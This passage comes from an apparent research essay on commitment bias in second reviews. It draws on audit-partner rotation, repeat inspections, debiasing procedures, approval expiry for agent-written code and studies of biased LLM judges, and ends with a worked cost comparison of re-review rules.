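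For re-review, though, the announcements matter most, because most of the other measures concern the current year's audit. One significant result out of six could still be luck, since six independent tests with no real effect would have a 26% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. The earlier finding by Laurion and colleagues makes luck less likely.

In the data from Gipper and colleagues, 38% of partner changes happened before the five-year limit, and companies were more likely to have announced a restatement in the year before an early change. Early changes had no reliable effect on audit quality in the following year, so they don't obviously explain why new partners' clients announce more restatements.

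Early changes of audit partner show why commitment is hard to separate from incentives. *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, a working paper published by the US audit regulator, reports that incoming partners are more senior, have better records and have more time for the client. It also finds that the partners they replace later receive lower ratings and fewer, less risky clients. A partner who expects these consequences has a good reason to keep quiet about an old error, even without any commitment to the earlier verdict.

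New partners and their teams also work longer hours in the first year. The old partner might have found just as many errors with the same extra time.

Results for compulsory changes alone are less encouraging. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* found no evidence that these changes materially improve audits. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), the researchers searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 such changes. That is a small sample for studying restatements, which are rare. At the 6% annual rate that Gipper and colleagues observed, 171 changes would produce only about ten restatement announcements in a year, and a rise of a third would add three or four.

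How long the whole accounting firm has worked for a client may also matter. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, found that misstatements took longer to discover and correct when the firm had been there longer. Commitment to past audits could explain this, but so could the firm growing complacent or close to its client.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

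Inspection records can be used to compare inspectors who return to a site with inspectors who are new to it. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. In about 15% of the audits, at least one member of the team had audited the factory before. These teams reported 4% fewer violations than entirely new teams, or about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5 (p = 0.03). Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

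Factories tend to improve between audits, which could make returning auditors look lenient. To account for this, Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for whether each was its first, second or later audit. Managers at the auditing company also said they assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so problems at a factory are less likely to have affected which auditors returned.

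A shorter list of violations could still be more accurate if returning auditors know which apparent problems are harmless. Short and colleagues expected familiarity to make audits less accurate, because auditors would look again at the problems they had noticed before and come to share the managers' point of view. They could not tell which mechanism was at work.

The auditors' checklist might allow a test of commitment. A factory with too few emergency exits probably had too few at the last visit, so a returning auditor who reports this now admits to having missed it before. A blocked aisle may be new, so reporting it doesn't imply an earlier mistake. If returning auditors under-report only the long-standing problems, commitment is a likely cause. If they under-report new problems too, complacency or friendship with the managers is more plausible.

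*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether the results of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants predicted later product recalls. Recalls are a better measure of inspection accuracy than violations. As Ball explains in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, a fall in violations may only mean that a plant has improved, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate.

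The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. In about a third of the inspections (1,570), the investigator had inspected the plant before, according to the study's appendix. The results of an investigator's first visit predicted future recalls well, but those of repeat visits predicted them much less well. This counts against the idea that returning investigators judge better because they know more, since that would have made their results better predictors of recalls.

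Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma that recalls also became more likely as the same investigator kept returning to a plant, whatever the result of the inspection (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). Ball suspects that investigators become complacent. Siemsen suggests that plants relax their standards once managers know the investigator. A third possibility is that the FDA sends the same investigators back to plants it already considers risky.

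According to a press release in DOTmed's *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA* (2017), rotating investigators could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%. That is true only if repeat visits by the same investigator cause the extra recalls.

All of this could happen without commitment to an earlier verdict. To look for such commitment, researchers could group repeat visits by the investigator's previous conclusion, since only someone who had passed the plant has a verdict to defend. If repeat visits were unreliable only after a pass, complacency alone would be a less convincing explanation.

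### What leaves with the original reviewer

The only statistically significant result in the study of 171 compulsory partner changes suggests that accounts are more likely to contain a material misstatement after the change, particularly when the accounting firm is also fairly new to the client. In that case, neither the partner nor the firm has had long to learn the business.

In *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025) found that high staff turnover makes banks worse at producing information about borrowers, which raises the banks' risk and lowers their performance. The effects were stronger when turnover reduced experience and expertise, and when the turnover was among loan officers.

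Accounting firms try to limit the loss by having the next partner "shadow" the current one before the handover. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of the study by Gipper and colleagues, also reports evidence of this practice. Shadowing passes on knowledge of the client, but it may pass on the old partner's conclusions too. In Luu and Stocker's visual experiments, people relied on an answer they had been given as heavily as on one they had reached themselves.

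When several people are replaced at once, fewer remain to pass on the old view. Gipper and colleagues found that companies announced more restatements when a new lead partner arrived together with a new review partner or senior manager. But the accounts from those years were also more likely to need correcting later. New teams may therefore find more old errors while making more of their own, although firms may be more likely to replace a whole team when a client is already in difficulty.

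### From loan files to agent-written code

Unlike the laboratory studies, these records cover bankers and auditors who approve real loans and accounts and can damage their careers by getting them wrong. The measured effects are modest. Provisions were 8.5% higher under a new chief executive, and returning factory auditors recorded 4% fewer violations. Commitment to an earlier decision may explain only part of either figure, or none of it.

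At the online shop, a colleague who takes over the payment code is in much the same position as the new bank executives. Nobody will notice if the colleague keeps the code and it works, but the colleague will share the blame if customers pay twice again. Reverting the change is the safe choice, even for someone who thinks it is probably sound. A company that compared the two reviewers' decisions could therefore blame the approver's bias for a difference caused by the newcomer's caution.

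The colleague would also lack what the developer learned from the first review, which would widen the gap. But much of that knowledge is easier to recover than a loan officer's impression of a borrower, because the colleague can read and run the same code.

A software company could also test the effect of incentives, which none of these records can isolate. Before its approvers look at a fault report, it could promise a random half of them that reversing an approval won't count against them. If that half judged the report as a fresh reviewer with the same information would, fear of the consequences was probably the main cause of approvers' reluctance to reverse themselves. If they were still less willing than a fresh reviewer to accept the report, commitment would be a more likely explanation.

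## Procedures that could protect a second review

A company can change who does the second review, what that person sees first, and what happens to approvers who reverse their decisions. No published experiment seems to have tested any of these procedures on people re-reviewing AI work they had approved. Most of the evidence comes from investment tasks or from judgments about crime and politics. The procedures also address different proposed causes of the bias.

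| Procedure | What it targets | Where people have tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different reviewer | Self-justification, loss framing, reputation | Investment and hiring tasks, one working organisation | Time to learn the code |
| Hiding the earlier verdict | Self-consistency | No direct test | Information from the first review |
| Reversal criteria written in advance | Self-justification, loss framing | Investment tasks | Criteria that miss surprises |
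| Considering the opposite | Uneven weighing of evidence | Social issues, personality judgments | A few minutes |
| Accountability for the process | Self-justification, reputation | Investment tasks and many other judgments | Audits |
| Approvals that expire | The old verdict standing by default | In use for AI-written code, but untested against bias | Repeated approvals |
| An AI model as second reviewer | Self-justification, reputation | Investment tasks, science questions | The model's own errors |

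### A different reviewer

The usual advice is to hand the decision to someone who has no earlier choice to justify. Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt also examined whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation, as part of their 2022 replication of Staw's experiment. FORRT records that replication as mixed.

The handover can fail if the newcomer identifies with the predecessor. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), 55 students took over Staw's failing company from an earlier participant called BG. Students asked to imagine BG's thoughts and feelings put more money into BG's failing division than students asked to stay objective ($d$ = 0.58).

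In another experiment, 54 students wrote about a day in a manager's life, half from his point of view, and then reviewed an employee he had hired, who had lost an important contract. Those who had taken the manager's perspective gave the employee more pay and holiday ($d$ = 0.59). In a third experiment, 33 economics students wrote about working either with others or alone before doing the investment task. Those who wrote about working with others reinvested more ($d$ = 0.96), although the essay had nothing to do with the company.

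These experiments were very small. Even if the effects are as large as reported, three studies of this size would all reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time, so the true effects are probably smaller. Gunia and colleagues also had no comparison group of original decision-makers, so their results don't show whether a sympathetic newcomer is as committed as the person they replace. Still, a teammate who hears the developer's reasoning in a friendly conversation may be less independent than the company thinks.

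A newcomer can also give up too easily. In a card game from *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, a player who had already made one investment could stop and keep 100 points, or continue and finish with 300 points for a win and nothing for a loss. Ignoring ties, continuing pays when

$$300\,(1 - p) > 100$$

where $p$ is the probability of losing, so players should continue whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. Players made both possible mistakes, quitting good hands and staying with bad ones. Their tendency to continue after their own first investment, described earlier, held whatever their chances, so it hurt them when the hand was bad and helped them when it was good. If code review works the same way, a new reviewer will reverse more faulty changes and also more sound ones.

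### Hiding the earlier verdict

A new reviewer who knows that the code was approved may assume it is sound, just as people in Luu and Stocker's visual experiments assumed that a coloured cue was correct. In a blind re-review, the company would give the new reviewer the code and the incident report but would not disclose the earlier approval.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from the card game, where a computer adviser sometimes made the first investment. Players knew whether the adviser had chosen at random or had made the best choice given the probabilities. At the same chance of losing, the odds that players continued were about 1.7 times as high after the perfect adviser's choice. The screen showed all the cards that determined the chance of losing, so players who could calculate it had no reason to care who had invested, but for the others the perfect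 adviser's choice was a useful hint.

Hiding an earlier approval from a new reviewer withholds useful evidence. By the earlier arithmetic, someone who is 43% confident in the payment code should become 63% confident on learning that an equally careful colleague had independently passed it, or somewhat less if the two tend to miss the same faults. A company could get most of the benefit of both hiding and showing the approval by having the new reviewer record an estimate before opening the earlier review, then revise that estimate afterward.

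A second review can rarely be completely blind after an incident. The code is live, so the new reviewer can guess that someone approved it. The company can still withhold the approver's identity, confidence and reasons.

### Deciding in advance what would reverse an approval

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) is the closest test of written reversal criteria. It compared several ways of making people respond to evidence about a losing investment. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed. The developer might write: "Revert this change if any customer pays twice in its first two weeks, unless the logs trace the charge to something else."

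The criterion should depend on what each mistake costs. Let $R$ be the cost of reverting a sound change and $F$ the cost of leaving a faulty one in place. Reverting is the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} < \frac{F}{R}$$

Suppose a needless revert wastes two days and an uncorrected fault wastes ten. The team should then revert whenever the odds that the code is sound fall below 5 to 1. An unbiased developer, whose odds after the incident report are 0.75 to 1, would revert. The developer who gave the report half its proper weight, whose odds are 2.6 to 1, would also revert. Only a developer who gave it less than about a quarter of its proper weight would keep the code. A rule based on the time each mistake wastes can therefore produce the right decision even when the person applying it is fairly biased.

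By the same arithmetic, many reverted changes will turn out to be sound. At odds of 5 to 1, reverting is wrong five times in six and still does as much good as harm. A team overcorrects when it reverts more often than the consequences justify, so it can't diagnose overcorrection just by counting the sound changes it reverted.

Criteria written in advance can't cover every surprise, and a committed approver could exploit a vague exception such as "unless the logs trace the charge to something else". Someone other than the approver should probably decide whether the exception applies. Asking approvers to write down what would change their minds seems safer than asking them why the code is good, because people can persuade themselves by writing arguments. However, nobody appears to have compared the two.

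### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports a better remedy for bias than telling people to be fair. In one experiment, described in Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017), people judged evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder. Some were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

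Considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair did. The same was true in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The strategy worked both when people were explicitly told to use it and when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

The developer could ask, "Would I find this log convincing if it pointed to one of the other two changes?" A new reviewer who is too eager to blame the code can ask the same question in reverse. This procedure suits the problem Schultze and colleagues found, where people collected balanced evidence but rated the favourable reports more generously. It wouldn't help a developer who judges the evidence fairly but can't bear to discard two days of work.

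A recent experiment on police investigations, *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026), is less encouraging. Some of its 293 participants were told to try to falsify their beliefs about a suspect, and some were told to concentrate on the evidence instead of the suspect. Neither instruction, nor both together, made people judge an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately, even though most participants had understood and remembered what they were asked to do. Brief instructions may be too weak to change how people weigh complicated evidence, or may distract them from it. Trying to disprove a belief is also vaguer than asking how one would have judged the same log with the opposite result.

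Software can show reviewers such prompts at the right moment. *Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes prototypes for a code-review website that address confirmation bias and decision fatigue. One was a comment form with three empty fields for solutions, because reviewers in a hurry may look for reasons to accept the existing code. Participants filled in the form but gave only one solution each, and some felt overwhelmed. Later versions offered advice, an example comment and a search tool.

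Eight people took part, three in the early tests and five experienced developers in the final one. The final test assessed whether the tools were clear, efficient and pleasant to use. It didn't measure whether the tools reduced bias in code review, which Jetzen and colleagues leave to future work. Testing that would require planted faults and a comparison group using the ordinary website.

In the usability tests, most participants ignored a button for asking an expert's opinion, some because they didn't want to annoy a senior colleague, so a company that wants second opinions should probably assign them automatically. Participants liked a guide that led them through the comments of the code's author on each change, and they skipped nothing, but the guide could influence what they wrote. If an AI agent wrote both the code and the guide, its explanation would influence how the reviewer saw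 the code from the start.

### Accountability for how a verdict was reached

Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful depends largely on what they have to answer for. Simonson and Staw found that judging people on how they made a decision reduced escalation of commitment, while judging them on how it turned out tended to increase it. For example, an approver whose bonus depends on having no incidents has a reason to deny that the approved change caused one. If the manager asks only what the approver checked, the approver can admit that the code failed without admitting to a careless review.

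That well-known result is in doubt. Other researchers repeated the accountability conditions with closely matched materials and found no effect of either kind. They tried again with more people and a stronger manipulation, and still found none.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. The useful kind, which he calls "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", requires that people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and that they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Because they don't know what the audience wants, they can't simply agree with it and have to anticipate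 objections.

A developer re-reviewing the payment code fails the last condition, because they already feel pressure to justify the earlier approval. Accountability should therefore be set up before the first review. For example, a company could tell reviewers that auditors from another team will pick one approval in 20 and ask how the reviewer checked it, whether or not the code has failed. National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) recommends controlled field trials before organisations adopt accountability schemes, and a company with hundreds of reviewers could run one by introducing the audits in randomly chosen teams first. There is little other evidence to rely on. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) describes earlier studies of whether an outcome or process focus improves performance as inconclusive.

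Another of Simonson and Staw's three most effective procedures, making bad outcomes less threatening, is more suitable for approvals that already exist. The promise suggested earlier, that reversing an approval won't count against the approver, would do this with almost no effort, though it would do little for someone defending the decision to themselves.

### Approvals that expire

Expiry rules are already in use on AI-written code, though GitHub's *About branch protection rules* describes them as optional. Their purpose is security. OpenSSF warns that without them, an attacker could add dangerous code after approval, just before the merge. Since 2023, GitHub has also counted an approval only towards the pull request it was given for, and has rejected merges made on a developer's own machine if their contents differ from the merge GitHub would create.

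When an approval expires, someone has to make a new decision to keep it, but expiry does nothing to make that decision fairer, particularly if the original approver makes it. The online shop's incident report also wouldn't trigger expiry, because it changed what people knew about the payment code without changing the code. A company could add a rule that an approval expires whenever someone files a credible fault report about the change, and have the system assign a different reviewer. This would at least prevent an approver from leaving a report unanswered.

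If approvals expire too often, reviewers could become careless. In *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline?*, Bazarova describes teams that approve several pull requests, merge one, and find that GitHub has dismissed the approvals on all the others, although their contents are the same. With ten approved changes, a team that renews every lost approval after each merge will make 45 extra approvals. If it renews approval only for the change it plans to merge next, it will still make nine. Reviewers who keep seeing unchanged code have good reason to click "approve" without reading it, and may do the same when something has changed. Graphite's tool *dismiss-stale-approvals* reduces this problem by comparing the old and new versions and dismissing approvals only if the proposed change itself is different.

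Yu and colleagues also propose that teams reviewing agent-written code limit any one person's share of the reviews, send long runs of approvals to a second reviewer, and show reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. These are remedies for habituation, and they didn't test them. Runs of approvals are also common even when reviewers are careful. If 90% of changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer will approve ten in a row about 35% of the time.

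### Giving the second look to an AI model

An AI model has no career to protect and can start each review without memory of the last one, but its judgment can still be biased. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tested 20 models for 30 biases and found every bias in at least some of them.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested specifically for escalation in OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, using 6,500 trials across four situations.

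| The model's role | Trials | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 2,000 | The model chose the failing division, or inherited it | Put $4.65 million or $5.18 million of $20 million back into it |
| Adviser | 2,000 | An executive wanted to reinvest in the failing division, or to move the money | Supported 0 of 500 or 63 of 500 plans |
| Two models deciding together | 500 | The models were equals, or one decided and the other advised | Escalated in 99.2% or 46.2% of trials |
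| Executive with a personal stake | 2,000 | None | Gave the failing division 69% of $50 million |

In the role of an investor, the model showed the opposite of commitment bias, giving slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had inherited ($d$ = −0.54). But the model read that its job depended on sound judgment only in the prompts where it had chosen the division, and this might have made it more cautious.

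The adviser results are hard to interpret, and they don't look like the sound cost-benefit reasoning described in the paper. The model rejected every plan to reinvest in the failing division, which looks sensible, but it also rejected most plans to take money out of it. After good results, it supported 86% of plans to move money away from the successful division and under 6% of plans to keep investing there.

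The paper's figures for pairs of models are inconsistent. The average share of money given to the consumer division was 46% in one group and 99% in the other, which would make the overall average about 73%, but the paper reports 49%. Both groups had also made the original choice, so the trials can't show whether that choice caused the escalation.

The executive with a personal stake had championed the failing division for 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and had a divorce and a child's tuition fees to pay for. The model may have kept funding the division because the character had backed it before, because the character stood to gain, or because the model was playing the part convincingly. A version without the personal details would have helped to separate these explanations. For now, the practical lesson is to avoid giving an AI reviewer a character with a personal stake in the outcome.

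Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct AI judges that started with false beliefs. They gave each judge instructions containing either a true or a false belief about a scientific topic. The judge then chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Debate usually left the misled judges wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most of the proprietary models, but only from 4% to 20%. Questioning a single consultant raised the accuracy of the misled Claude Sonnet 4 judges from 11% to 21%, but lowered the accuracy of the correctly informed ones from 92% to 75%.

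A judge that keeps a belief from its instructions may just be following those instructions, so these results don't show that models become committed to their own verdicts. They are still a reason to be careful about what goes into an AI reviewer's instructions, because "This code has passed review" could have a similar effect to the false beliefs in the experiment.

Judges without implanted beliefs started out much more accurate, so debate had fewer errors to correct. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all these judges and might do better.

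Using several AI judges helped only under some conditions. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the only correct judge gave up its answer 26% of the time, while the only incorrect judge switched to the correct answer 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 19% and 26%. Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, but requiring three copies of the same model to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. For the payment code, this suggests asking several different models for verdicts before any of them sees another's answer.

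### A worked comparison

Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 agent-written changes, of which 50 are faulty. Fault reports later come in for 40 of the faulty changes and, mistakenly, for 60 sound ones, so 100 changes need a second review. The company can assign each change to its original approver or to a new reviewer with or without the approver's notes.

Every rate here is an assumption:

- A reviewer who knew the code well and had no commitment would reverse 80% of the faulty changes.
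- Commitment lowers the original approver's rate by 20 points.
- A new reviewer without notes knows the code less well, which lowers the rate by 5 points.
- Notes restore that knowledge but pass on half of the approver's commitment, lowering the rate by 10 points.

| Who decides | Faulty changes reversed, of 40 (assumed rate) | Sound changes reversed, of 60 (assumed rate) | Review hours (assumed hours per change) |
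|---|---|---|---|
| Original approver | 24 (60%) | 6 (10%) | 100 (1) |
| New reviewer | 30 (75%) | 12 (20%) | 200 (2) |
| New reviewer with notes | 28 (70%) | 9 (15%) | 150 (1.5) |

The new reviewer without notes catches the most faults, but only because commitment costs so much in this example. If commitment lowers the approver's rate by $c$ points, the three rates are

$$\text{approver} = 80 - c, \qquad \text{with notes} = 80 - \tfrac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{without notes} = 75$$

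A new reviewer without notes is best only if $c$ is above 10. Below 10, notes help more than they harm, and below 5, even the original approver catches more faults than a new reviewer without notes.

The Göttingen experiments give a rough idea of $c$. If the gap of 0.38 standard deviations in how people rated evidence shifted their decisions by the same amount, the approver's rate would fall from 80% to 68%, making $c$ about 12 and the two kinds of new reviewer almost equal. If the true effect is half as large, $c$ is about 6 and the reviewer with notes is best. The share of commitment that a new reviewer picks up from notes is even less certain, because Gunia and colleagues showed only that sympathy with a predecessor can increase escalation. Notes that record what the approver tested, without the verdict or the reasons for it, might reduce that share.

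Wrong reversals also take time. If each one takes two working days, or 16 hours, reviews and wrong reversals together take 196 hours with the original approver, 294 with a new reviewer who has notes and 392 with one who doesn't. The company could also revert all 100 changes without reviewing them first. That would undo all 40 faults and take 960 hours, assuming the two days per sound change include working out that it can be restored.

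| Cost of leaving one fault in place | Cheapest rule under these assumptions |
|---|---|
| Under about 25 hours | Original approver |
| 25 to 49 hours | New reviewer with notes |
| 49 to 57 hours | New reviewer without notes |
| Over 57 hours | Revert every change named in a report |

At the earlier figure of ten days, or 80 hours, per uncorrected fault, reverting everything takes the fewest total hours, but that depends on how often reports are wrong. If they named 300 sound changes instead of 60, reverting everything would waste 4,800 hours, and some kind of review would again save time overall.

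None of these rules would uncover the ten faulty changes that nobody reported. They are among 900 unreported changes, so a new reviewer checking these at random would need about 240 hours to find one, even if they still recognised 75% of faults without a report to guide them.
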